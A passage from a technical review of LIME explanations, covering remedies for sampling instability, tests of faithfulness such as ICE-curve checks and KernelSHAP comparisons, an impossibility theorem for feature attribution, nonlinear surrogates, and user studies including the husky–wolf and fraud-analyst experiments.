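A jump in the explanation between two similar cases may not be a fault. *ExSum*, a 2022 paper on explanations and model understanding, gives the example of a decision tree that sends cases with values of 2.99 and 3.01 down different branches. It argues that if the model uses different reasoning for the two cases, correct explanations of them must differ too.

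The running example contains jumps of both kinds. Moving A's $x_2$ from 0.51 to 0.49 causes the bin-edge jump described earlier, with a ratio of about 19, although nothing special happens in the model there. Moving A's $x_3$ from 0.01 to −0.01 changes the coefficients for $x_2$ and $x_3$ from 0.40 to −0.40, for a ratio of 56. This jump is correct because the model's slope in $x_2$ reverses at $x_3=0$. Both ratios grow without limit as the two instances get closer to the edge, so the measure can't distinguish a faulty jump from a correct one.

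When LIME gives two neighbouring instances different explanations, their ICE curves can show whether the model is responsible. The two instances on either side of $x_2=0.5$ have the same curve for $x_2$ and nearly the same curves for the other features. The model behaves similarly for both, so the jump must come from LIME. The two instances on either side of $x_3=0$ have curves for $x_2$ that slope in opposite directions, so the model does behave differently for them. Drawing the curves takes little computation, but single-feature curves can miss a difference that appears only when several features change together.

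Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola anticipate the objection and say that an explanation used for debugging should probably include the model's erratic behaviour. If the explanation is meant to help people understand both the model and the phenomenon being predicted, they think it should ignore that behaviour, and may even need to be more stable than the model. This is much the same as choosing between being true to the model and being true to the data. But for a loan applicant who falls on the wrong side of a sharp jump in the model's output, that jump is probably the most important thing to know about.

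*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) shows that models that are smooth near an instance tend to have stable explanations there. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that for C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous features, the ratio can't exceed the model's steepest slope divided by $2\sigma$ with enough samples, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the samples. Doubling the spread halves this limit but also makes the explanation less local.

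How a model is trained can also affect the stability of its explanations. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit) compares ordinary credit models with models trained to minimise the cost of mistakes on each loan. On four public datasets, the cost-sensitive models saved money, but their LIME and SHAP explanations were significantly less stable, especially when one outcome was much rarer than the other. A lender that changes its training objective should repeat its stability tests.

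### Deciding when to stop sampling

The simplest way to reduce sampling noise is to use more samples, but it's hard to know in advance how many are needed. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) use a statistical test to decide this in their method, *S-LIME*. The method builds the explanation by repeatedly adding the feature most strongly correlated with what the surrogate hasn't yet explained. Before adding a feature, it tests whether that feature's correlation exceeds the runner-up's by enough that a repeat run would probably choose the same feature.

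If $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ are the two correlations, estimated from $n$ samples, the method requires

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}}.$$

Here $\hat\sigma^2/n$ is the estimated variance of the lead, and the 2 accounts for the repeat run's own noise. $Z_\alpha$ sets the confidence level and is 1.64 for 95%. If the lead is too small, S-LIME calculates how many samples would make it significant and starts again with that many. For example, if 1,000 samples give a standardized lead of 0.8 when 1.64 is needed, the new sample size is $1000\times(1.64/0.8)^2$, or about 4,200.

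The test can't reliably rank features with equal coefficients, such as $x_2$ and $x_3$ in the running example, no matter how many samples it uses. Zhou and colleagues therefore set a maximum number of samples, after which S-LIME returns whatever order it has. The queries used to try to separate $x_2$ from $x_3$ are unnecessary for anyone who only wants to know that they are the top two features.

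Zhou and colleagues measured stability with the Jaccard index, the number of features two runs share divided by the number that appear in either run. They explained a random forest's prediction on a breast cancer dataset 20 times. The average index for the top feature alone was 0.61 with LIME and 1.0 with S-LIME. For the top five features, it was 0.59 with LIME and 0.85 with S-LIME.

The difference was even larger for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 measurements, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. For two patients, the index for the top five features was 0.26 and 0.18 with LIME, and 1.0 and 0.78 with S-LIME. But LIME was limited to 1,000 samples in these tests, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the cancer data and 100,000 for sepsis, so much of the improvement may come from the extra samples. Zhou and colleagues add that a linear model with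 a few features may not suit such a network.

### Other remedies

*DLIME* (2019) removes sampling noise by replacing LIME's random samples with real cases. It groups the training data into clusters, assigns the instance to the cluster most common among its nearest neighbours, and fits the surrogate to the cases in that cluster, so repeated runs give the same result. Two similar instances may still get very different explanations unless they fall in the same cluster and so share the same data. The method needs access to the training data, and the surrogate may be poor when the cluster has few cases.

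*BayLIME* (2020) combines LIME's samples with a prior, a belief about the coefficients before sampling, which can come from another explanation method. The more weight the prior has, the less the result varies between runs or with the kernel width. For example, if the prior puts the coefficient of $x_2$ at 0 and has the same weight as the samples, the standard deviation falls from 0.12 to 0.06, but the coefficient also falls from 0.40 to 0.20. If the prior is wrong, the explanation therefore becomes more stable but less accurate. With an uninformative prior, BayLIME is about as stable as LIME.

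BayesLIME, a different method despite the name, uses Bayesian statistics to put an interval around each coefficient. Users can tell from the interval when repeated runs may disagree, but it does not make the runs agree. Zhou and colleagues describe their test as a counterpart that doesn't require choosing a prior.

In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) adjust the kernel width instead. On a simple curve, they found that widening the kernel made the coefficients more stable but the surrogate less accurate. OptiLIME therefore looks for the widest kernel at which the surrogate still reaches an accuracy chosen by the user, such as an $R^2$ of 0.9. In their example, the search tried 60 widths, which took at least 60 runs of LIME. There may also be no width that meets the target. In the running example with binning on, no width gives an $R^2$ above about 0.6. Once the width is chosen,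 only more samples will reduce the remaining noise.

*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2023) proposes LINEX, a method meant to reduce sharp changes in explanation between similar instances. For example, it aims to avoid telling one loan applicant to raise their salary and a very similar applicant to lower theirs. LINEX creates several sets of samples around the instance and fits a model to each, so that a feature tends to drop out if its effect is positive in some sets and negative in others. If the direction is the same in all of them, LINEX favours the smaller effect.

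That caution is sensible when giving advice. In the running example, the slope in $x_2$ reverses near $x_3=0$, so LINEX would tend to drop $x_2$. The applicant would avoid bad advice about $x_2$ but wouldn't learn that it has a large effect whose direction depends on $x_3$.

| Remedy | Effect on sampling noise | Effect on jumps between neighbours | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More samples | Halves it for four times the queries | None | Queries |
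| S-LIME | Makes the choice of features repeatable | None | Queries, up to a set maximum |
| DLIME | Removes it | Removes some, may create others at cluster edges | Needs training data, weak where data are sparse |
| BayLIME | Reduces it in line with the prior's weight | Can shrink them if neighbours share a prior | Pulls the answer towards the prior |
| BayesLIME | Reports it as an interval | None | Choosing a prior |
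| OptiLIME | Reduces it if a wider kernel is accurate enough | Can shrink them by widening the kernel | Dozens of LIME runs, a less local explanation |
| LINEX | Not its main purpose | Reduces them | May drop features with large effects |

Changing the surrogate is another option. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, replaced the linear surrogate with a decision tree or a random forest and reported more stable explanations for four classifiers of network traffic. A small tree is still readable, but a random forest is itself hard enough to interpret that people use LIME to explain it.

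For most users, drawing more samples seems the best first step, because it reduces the noise without changing what LIME estimates. The other methods are more useful when queries take a lot of time or money, or when the problem is something other than noise.

### Repeatable but wrong

Fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same explanation every time, but that explanation is still one random draw. This hides the noise from the user without reducing it. In the running example, a seed that happens to put $x_1$ first will put it first in every run.

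An explanation with no sampling noise can still be wrong. With unlimited samples, default LIME would always give $x_2$ a coefficient of 0.40, although the slope for $x_2$ at instance A is 5. Patel points out that even a method that returned the same numbers for every prediction would be perfectly stable.

Recording the seed lets someone else reproduce a published explanation exactly. But a lender could try different seeds until a borderline feature drops out of the top five, then publish that run. An auditor can guard against this by running LIME with new seeds and checking how often the feature appears in the top five.

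## Testing whether a LIME explanation is faithful to the model

Testing whether LIME's coefficients describe the black box, and not just whether they repeat, means comparing the explanation with the black box's own outputs.

### The weighted R-squared

The Python package returns a weighted $R^2$ with each explanation:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,\big(f(z_i)-g(z_i')\big)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\big(f(z_i)-\bar f\,\big)^2}.$$

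Here $\pi_i$ is the weight of perturbed sample $i$, $f(z_i)$ is the black box's output, $g(z_i')$ is the surrogate's output, and $\bar f$ is the weighted average of the black box's outputs. A value of 1 means that the surrogate matches the black box on every sample, and 0 means that it does no better than always predicting $\bar f$.

At the default settings, $R^2$ for instance A is about 0.01, which is a clear warning of a poor fit. The table compares the original black box with one that differs only in the weight of $x_1$, raised from 0.2 to 20. It also includes a model without the interaction.

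| Black box | $R^2$, binning on | $R^2$, binning off | Does LIME describe $x_2$ and $x_3$ correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0.01 | 0.25 | No |
| $f$ with a weight of 20 on $x_1$ | 0.59 | 0.94 | No |
| $0.2\,x_1+5\,x_2$ | 0.62 | 1.00 | Yes |

In the second row, the coefficients for $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the same as in the first. The fit looks good only because $x_1$ now causes most of the variation in the output, and LIME gets $x_1$ right. With binning on, even the linear model in the third row can't get above 0.62, because the surrogate ignores differences within a bin. The scores of 0.59 and 0.62 are therefore close, even though only one of the two explanations describes $x_2$ correctly.

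A more serious problem is that LIME calculates $R^2$ from its own samples, which spread over the whole dataset. $R^2$ therefore measures the surrogate's fit to all those samples, and A is one point near their edge. The package also returns the surrogate's prediction for the instance itself, which is easy to compare with the black-box model's prediction. For A, the surrogate predicts 0.72 and the black-box model predicts 3.89.

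### Error on fresh nearby points

A better test compares the black-box model with the LIME surrogate on new points close to the instance. The user chooses a distance that matters to them, draws points within it, runs both models on those points and calculates the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the models' outputs. It helps to compare this error with that of a trivial baseline, such as one that repeats the black-box model's prediction for the instance at every point.

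If we let each of A's features vary by up to 0.1 in either direction, the competitor, which uses no surrogate, has an error of 0.29, compared with 3.18 for default LIME and 1.55 for LIME with binning off. When the weight on $x_1$ is 20, the unbinned surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.94, but its error is still 1.55, which is higher than the competitor's 1.19.

How far from A to test the surrogate is a judgement call. The black box is exactly linear within 0.1 of A, where a surrogate with the right slopes could score perfectly, but it isn't linear within 1 of A, so no linear surrogate could score perfectly there. The error also includes any constant offset, which doesn't matter to someone who reads only the coefficients. Also checking the correlation between the two models' outputs would distinguish a constant offset from wrong slopes.

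### Changing the top features

If the explanation is faithful, changing the features it ranks highest should move the model's output more than changing the others. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a version of this test in 2016 on classifiers of book and DVD reviews. They marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy and checked whether deleting those words changed the predicted class. They then removed the same words from the surrogate's list and checked whether the surrogate correctly predicted the effect of the deletion. LIME did better than three other ways of choosing words for all four types of classifier they tried.

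In 2026, Amoukou and Brunel used a common variant for tabular data. They set the top few features to zero, then the bottom few, and recorded how much the model's error rose in each case. This design has two limitations as a test of faithfulness. The error is measured against the true outcomes, so a feature that moves the predictions without making them worse on average looks unimportant. Zero is also not a neutral value. For example, setting A's $x_3$ to 0 leaves the prediction at 3.89, because the jump comes just below 0.

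Drawing replacement values from real cases avoids the second problem, but it produces some odd combinations when features are correlated. For A, replacing $x_2$ this way changes the output by 3.91 on average, replacing $x_3$ changes it by 3.75, and replacing $x_1$ changes it by 0.15. LIME also puts $x_1$ last, so it passes the test if we look only at the order. It fails on size because replacing $x_2$ changes the output about 26 times as much as replacing $x_1$, but LIME's coefficient for $x_2$ is only twice as large as its coefficient for $x_1$.

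### Checking the coefficients against ICE curves

The instance's ICE curves provide a test for each coefficient separately.

1. Draw the curve for every feature in the explanation and, if there are few enough, for those left out.
2. With binning on, take the average height of the curve inside the instance's bin and subtract its average height in the other bins. With binning off, use the slope of the curve around the instance.
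3. Compare the result with the LIME coefficient, first the sign and then the size.

The second step matters because a binned coefficient isn't a slope, so comparing the two would produce false alarms. For example, the slope for A's $x_3$ is zero, but the curve is on average 5.00 higher in A's bin than in the other three.

| Feature | LIME coefficient | Same comparison on the ICE curve | Range of the ICE curve |
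|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| $x_2$ | 0.40 | 5.00 | 10 |
| $x_3$ | 0.40 | 5.00 | 7.5 |

LIME's coefficient for $x_1$ is right, but its coefficients for the other two features are too low by a factor of more than 12 because its wide neighbourhood averages over cases with opposite slopes. Unlike $R^2$, the check also shows which coefficients are unreliable. Its result would be the same if the weight on $x_1$ were 20. With 20 features and 100 grid points per feature, the check takes 2,000 queries, fewer than the 5,000 LIME uses.

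LIME and ICE curves can disagree even when both are correct. The loan applicant whose income and savings are each enough for approval has flat ICE curves for both, whereas a version of LIME that switches each feature off in half its samples gives each a coefficient of 0.5. Changing either feature alone doesn't affect approval, but each one matters once the other is switched off. A mismatch reliably indicates an interaction like this, and a two-feature surface will usually show which kind. If features are correlated, parts of the ICE curve may also rest on extrapolation, so the comparison is worth repeating with only the part supported by data.

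### Tests with known answers

None of these checks says how often LIME goes wrong. For that, researchers run it on models whose workings they already know.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness in their 2016 paper using two kinds of readable classifier, logistic regression and decision trees, trained to use at most 10 words for any one review. LIME also listed 10 words, and its lists included over 90% of the words the classifier had used on both the book and the DVD reviews. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

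The result is valid but limited, because recall measures only whether the explanation includes the words the classifier used. A word counts even if its coefficient has the wrong size or sign. If the classifier used five words, an explanation listing ten could reach 100% recall with five irrelevant words.

Garreau and von Luxburg later found that LIME's tabular version can give a feature a nonzero coefficient where a tree's output is flat. The simplest case is a model of two features that returns 1 in a single cell of LIME's four-by-four grid of bins and 0 everywhere else. For an instance inside that cell, both features get a coefficient of 0.34 at the software's default kernel width. For an instance in the same column but a different row, which shares only its $x_1$ bin with the cell, LIME gives $x_1$ a coefficient of 0.22, although changing $x_1$ alone could not move the prediction off 0.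 This coefficient is the same however many rows separate the instance from the cell, because LIME weights each sample only by how many of its bins differ from the instance's.

The ICE check detects this. The curve for $x_1$ is flat, so it gives 0 where LIME gives 0.22. For $x_2$, the curve gives −0.33 and LIME gives −0.11, so they at least have the same sign.

Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the artefact on a trained regression tree, and their formula extends to random forests. They found the same pattern with Gaussian kernels, another common building block of models. They expect the artefact to be less visible with many features, because instances then line up with such a cell less often. They suggest that a distance based on more than the bins might help.

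Amoukou and Brunel's piecewise models are a harder test. In the first, the output is $x_1+x_2$ if $x_6$ is at or below 0, and $x_3+x_4$ otherwise, so only two of these four features matter for any given case. The second adds squares and square roots, and the third uses products of features. All features are independent. Amoukou and Brunel left out the features that select the formula, such as $x_6$, counted how many of the locally used features each method ranked at the top, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

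| Method | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, default settings | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Exact Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| One global ranking for all cases | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Their regional method | 97% | 86% | 67% |

Picking at random from the features in each formula, excluding the switches, would find 50% on average in all three models. LIME does barely better than that on the first model and worse on the other two.

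The wide kernel is again the cause. With six features, only about 52% of the weight of LIME's samples falls on the instance's side of the switch in $x_6$, so LIME gives the features used only on the other side nearly as much credit as those the model uses for this instance. Exact Shapley values have a similar problem. In the first model, they credit a feature in use with three quarters of its value and an unused feature with a quarter, so an unused $x_3$ ranks above $x_1$ if it is more than three times as large.

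The last row calls for some caution because Amoukou and Brunel ran this comparison to promote their own regional method, and the test models consist of regions. LIME's low scores don't depend on that, though they do depend on its default width. One could also defend crediting $x_3$ on the grounds that it would matter if $x_6$ changed, but the question here is about this case, with $x_6$ at its current value.

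The 90% result from 2016 and the 40–50% result from 2026 are compatible. A sparse text classifier ignores nearly all the words in a review, and LIME usually gives small coefficients to features that a model never uses. In the piecewise models, most features affect the output for some inputs but not others. LIME is much worse at distinguishing the features that affect the prediction being explained from those that affect only other predictions, which is what a local explanation is meant to do.

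### KernelSHAP and the disagreement between methods

A natural reaction is to run a second method and see whether it agrees. The usual choice is KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It is a close relative of LIME. It too switches features on and off, queries the black box and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. But a sample with $s$ of $M$ features switched on gets the weight

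$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}.$$

With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a sample with one or nine switched on 70 times the weight of a sample with five. LIME's weights fall steadily as more features are switched off, from 1 to 0.41 at the default width. KernelSHAP's weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, so the surrogate must match the black box exactly at the instance and at the baseline. With KernelSHAP's weights, the surrogate's coefficients are Shapley values. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that KernelSHAP also doesn't bin the features. It switches a feature off by replacing its value with one taken from other cases.

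Here are three accounts of A's prediction.

| Feature | LIME | KernelSHAP | Slope of $f$ at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| $x_2$ | 0.40 | 1.88 | 5 |
| $x_3$ | 0.40 | 1.88 | 0 |

KernelSHAP's values add up to 3.89, the prediction minus the average prediction of 0. This is useful, but it isn't evidence that the values describe the neighbourhood. The value for $x_2$ is half of the 3.75 that $x_2$ and $x_3$ produce jointly, not its slope at A or the difference of 5 on its ICE curve.

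LIME and KernelSHAP agree on the top two features here, while the slopes put $x_1$ second. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how many of the top features two methods share, whether the shared features have the same rank, and whether they have the same sign. Across four datasets of tables, text and images, they found that six popular methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, often disagreed about the same prediction.

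Part of any such disagreement may be sampling noise. Part of it is harmless because the methods measure different things, as the table shows. The disagreement becomes harmful when a user who doesn't understand that difference picks whichever result looks best.

Agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP doesn't prove that either explanation is faithful. Both methods combine feature values that may never occur together, so they can share a mistake. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues also showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that one can build a discriminatory model whose explanations from both methods look harmless.

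### An impossibility result

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that better engineering can't remove some of these failures. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as Shapley values. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the attributions for each model, which lets us compute attributions for an additive model one feature at a time.

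The theorem also assumes that the black box could be any member of a fairly rich class of models, such as neural networks, in which a model's predictions can change near the instance without changing much elsewhere. Under these assumptions, in the worst case, someone who sees only the attributions can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the prediction.

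Suppose a model depends only on $x_2$, returns 3.75 at $x_2=0.75$, and averages 0 over the data. By completeness, the attribution to $x_2$ at that point must be 3.75. The model $5\,x_2$ fits this description and increases at 0.75. Another model could fit it too but decrease there. Both would have the same attribution, so the attribution can't show whether increasing $x_2$ slightly would raise or lower the prediction.

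The theorem as it stands doesn't cover LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that LIME's large-sample coefficients are linear in the model, but they aren't complete. The coefficients for A add up to 0.99, not to the prediction of 3.89. LIME still has the same problem, though. If we reverse the slope of the black box $f$ in $x_2$ only within 0.05 of A in all three features, and keep the prediction for A at 3.89, a slight increase in $x_2$ now lowers the prediction. But on average only about one of LIME's 5,000 samples falls in that region, so the coefficients barely change. Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that models with nearly equal outputs everywhere get nearly equal coefficients, but we can learn little from nearly equal coefficients about how a model behaves right at the instance.

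The result concerns the worst case. It rules out a general guarantee from the attributions alone, but they may still be useful for the models people actually train, and someone who knows that the black box is close to linear near the instance has grounds to trust them. Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating the question precisely and then querying the model about it directly. An ICE curve does that for questions about one feature. In the altered model, a grid of 100 points would put five or six inside the cube, and the curve would visibly fall there.

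### More flexible surrogates

If a linear model can't approximate the black-box model well, one can fit a nonlinear model instead, but it is unclear whether people can still interpret it.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) proposes HF-LIME, a variant of LIME that samples from a ball around the instance, as the earlier method LEMON does, and fits a surrogate made of connected straight pieces. The paper tests it on five datasets, with three types of black box and six kernel widths, by measuring the error on 50,000 fresh points near the instance. HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's.

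LEMON keeps a linear surrogate and still has an error 47% below LIME's, so better sampling accounts for much of the gain. Adding bends to the surrogate often halved the remaining error for random forests, but for a neural network on the credit data it reduced that error by only 4–11% at all but the narrowest width. LEMON did better than HF-LIME in two of the 90 comparisons.

The gap to LIME is probably overstated when the kernel is wide. LIME fits its surrogate to samples from the whole dataset, while the test points centre on the instance. In one case its error in predicting a probability is 0.985, whereas a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would never have an error above 0.5. An error that large suggests that the surrogate's line was extended far beyond the points LIME fitted it to.

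Shrestha and colleagues also say that their surrogate is about as readable as a linear one, but they did not test this on people. One reason to doubt it is that HF-LIME reports a feature's contribution by combining the coefficients of all the pieces that involve it. For example, the V-shaped function $5\,|x_2|$ consists of one piece that rises to the right of 0 and one that rises to the left, each with a coefficient of 5. If combining means adding, HF-LIME would report 10 for $x_2$ on both sides, although the slope is +5 on the right and −5 on the left. The error on fresh points would not reveal this mistake, because the surrogate itself would fit perfectly.

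Trees are the other main option. They suit the running example, where the rule "if $x_3$ is at or above 0, the prediction rises with $x_2$" is short and true. LIMEtree, by Sokol and Flach (2025), uses regression trees that predict several classes at once, so the explanations for different classes come from the same tree. However, ordinary trees choose one split at a time. In the running example, neither $x_2$ nor $x_3$ explains much until the tree has split on the other, so a greedy tree could easily choose a poor first split.

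Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, start from such a tree, convert it into a small neural network and replace each yes/no split with a gradual one. They then train the network further on LIME's weighted samples, which adjusts all the splits together. Their black box was a neural network with four hidden layers, and they measured fidelity with $R^2$ on perturbed samples. These are four of their eight datasets.

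| Dataset | Linear surrogate | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree had the best fit on seven of the eight datasets, sometimes by a wide margin. On Ames Housing, the plain linear surrogate fit clearly better, so more flexibility doesn't guarantee a better fit. On California Housing, an ordinary tree achieved most of the improvement over the linear surrogate. If the surrogates were scored on the same samples they were trained on, the flexible ones also had an advantage that would disappear on fresh points.

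The neural tree's explanations were less repeatable on some datasets. On Digits, the average similarity between runs was 0.816, compared with 0.980 for the linear surrogate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation may raise the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but a user who has only one explanation can't tell whether it is the most faithful.

They also say that a reader can still trace a path from the root to a leaf, but the rule along that path leaves out the other branches, which also contribute to the prediction because the splits are gradual. At the sharpness they chose, and before further training, a case that is 0.5 past a threshold counts as only 46% of the way to a definite "yes".

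ABLE, which Khadka, Shree and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the surrogate linear but changes the samples used to fit it. It starts from slightly noisy copies of the instance. For each copy, it searches for a small change that flips the predicted class, then for a small change that flips it back. The two changed points lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary, and the surrogate learns to separate these pairs. Khadka and colleagues report better fidelity and stability than earlier methods on six datasets with three neural network designs.

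ABLE's linear surrogate keeps its explanations readable, but the method works only for classifiers and shows only what separates the classes nearby. Like Laugel and colleagues' boundary sampling, it would give $x_2$ almost no weight in an explanation of A's approval.

In all three evaluations, the people who proposed the method also chose the measures and ran the tests. For now, it seems safer to treat the gains as promising and to run the fresh-point and ICE checks on any surrogate one uses.

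## What user studies show

An explanation can be stable and faithful and still not help the person who reads it. User studies test whether it helps, but in different ways. Some measure how confident people feel, others whether people can predict the model's output, and a few whether people make better decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies in which people decide with a model's advice, treats trust as a subjective measure and accuracy and over-reliance as objective ones. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

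### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

Two of the three human experiments that Ribeiro and colleagues ran in 2016 used a classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism that relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". They trained a second classifier after removing many of these words by hand. Choosing between the two by accuracy on held-out posts would favor the worse one. The original scored 94.0% on those posts and the second 88.6%, but on web pages about the two subjects, which lack the quirks of the posts, the original scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%.

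Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw two classifiers' explanations of six documents and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each explanation showed six words. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning, and each version of the experiment had 100 participants. They were good at picking the better classifier in every version. They did better with LIME than with a greedy method that removes one word at a time, and better when an algorithm chose documents whose explanations covered many important words than when the documents were random.

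This is evidence that people made a better decision about which model to use. But no group saw the documents and predictions without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations added. Ribeiro and colleagues partly address this gap by citing an earlier study in which participants looked at many mistakes on the same data without noticing the problem.

In the repair experiment, ten workers each saw ten explanations of ten words and marked the words that the worse classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker. They then ran two more rounds, in which five more workers marked words for each classifier from the previous round, and ended with 250 classifiers. Each classifier took just under 11 minutes of human work. Accuracy rose on the web pages, which the workers never saw.

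The task suits LIME well because almost anyone can tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, whereas few people could say which of 20 financial features a loan model should ignore.

### The husky and wolf study

For the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

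The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three independent judges read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

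After the students saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow or the background rose from 12 to 25. The second change is too large to be due to chance, but the explanations may not have caused it, because no control group looked at the photographs twice without them. Being asked the same questions again may have suggested to the students that something was wrong, and 12 had already thought of snow.

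The study also had no good classifier for comparison. If LIME's explanations made people suspicious of every model, trust would have fallen in the same way. The result therefore supports the claim that LIME can help people with training in machine learning notice a crude flaw, but it doesn't show that they would judge a sound model correctly or make better decisions about individual photographs.

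### Predicting the model's output

An explanation that improves someone's understanding of a model should make them better at predicting what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested for this improvement in 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. The models were neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each student worked with LIME or one of four other methods, and ten came back for a second test with a different method and dataset.

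Students took two kinds of test. In forward simulation, they studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and predicted its output for new cases, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. The model got half the new cases wrong, so students couldn't succeed just by guessing the true answer. In counterfactual simulation, they saw a case and the model's prediction, then predicted the output for an altered version of the case, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

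| LIME's results | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% margin | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census data, both tests | +11.25 | ±8.83 | 0.014 |
| Film reviews, both tests | +0.99 | ±9.58 | 0.834 |
| Forward simulation, both datasets | +5.70 | ±9.05 | 0.197 |
| Counterfactual simulation, both datasets | +5.25 | ±10.59 | 0.309 |

The gain on census data is the best evidence that LIME helps people predict a model's output. Practice probably doesn't explain the gain, because students who saw a combination of four methods also had a second attempt and gained only 0.33 points. However, Hase and Bansal made ten comparisons, one for each method on each dataset. If none of the methods helped and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 13% chance that at least one reached a p-value of 0.014. The margins of error are also wide enough that the study could have missed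 a useful effect of LIME on text.

One failure shows why text may be harder. The model rated a review positive partly because it called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". Replacing three words made the prediction negative. LIME had listed all three, but with weights below 0.04 against a baseline of 0.91, so a reader would have expected the prediction to stay positive. LIME estimates the effect of deleting words, so its weights don't account for the words that replace them.

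The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME got the highest average rating on both datasets, including film reviews, where it hardly improved their accuracy. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students were right more often when they rated the explanation highly. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing people's understanding.

### Decisions about fraud

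People rarely have to predict a model's output as part of their job. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested LIME on a real task with three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed online purchases that a random forest had scored as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. They worked first with the transaction data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with both the score and an explanation listing six features.

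The analysts' accuracy was 62.0% without the model, 51.0% when they saw its score, and 58.6% when they saw the score and LIME. The improvement from adding LIME was not statistically significant, and accuracy remained lower than without the model. The analysts agreed with each other on 85% of a small shared set of cases with LIME, compared with 63% with the score alone, but higher agreement does not show that their answers were correct.

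In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. Half the transactions in the 2021 study were fraudulent, whereas the new study used the actual rate of 15%. The researchers let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague and used 500 transactions per condition. As a placebo, they added explanations that listed randomly chosen features.

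Accuracy is a poor measure here because 15% of transactions were fraudulent, so someone who approved everything would be 85% accurate. The main measure was therefore the revenue lost through mistakes, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would earn. A missed fraud adds more to this loss than a blocked sale of the same value.

| 2022 results | Data only | Data and score | Score and LIME | Score and random features |
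|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost | 9.5% | 8.9% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| Accuracy | 76.6% | 82.2% | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Share of frauds caught | 48.6% | 49.3% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Seconds per decision | 79.2 | 51.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |
| Decisions the analyst felt sure of | 12% | 24% | 36% | Similar to score alone |

The score made the analysts faster. LIME made no significant difference to revenue or to any measure of accuracy, and the three real explanation methods combined slowed the analysts down. Yet the analysts felt sure of their decisions 50% more often with LIME than with the score alone. They used the placebo, which gave random explanations, last and felt less sure with it, so growing familiarity with the task can't fully explain their confidence. They could apparently tell sensible explanations from random ones, but this didn't improve their work.

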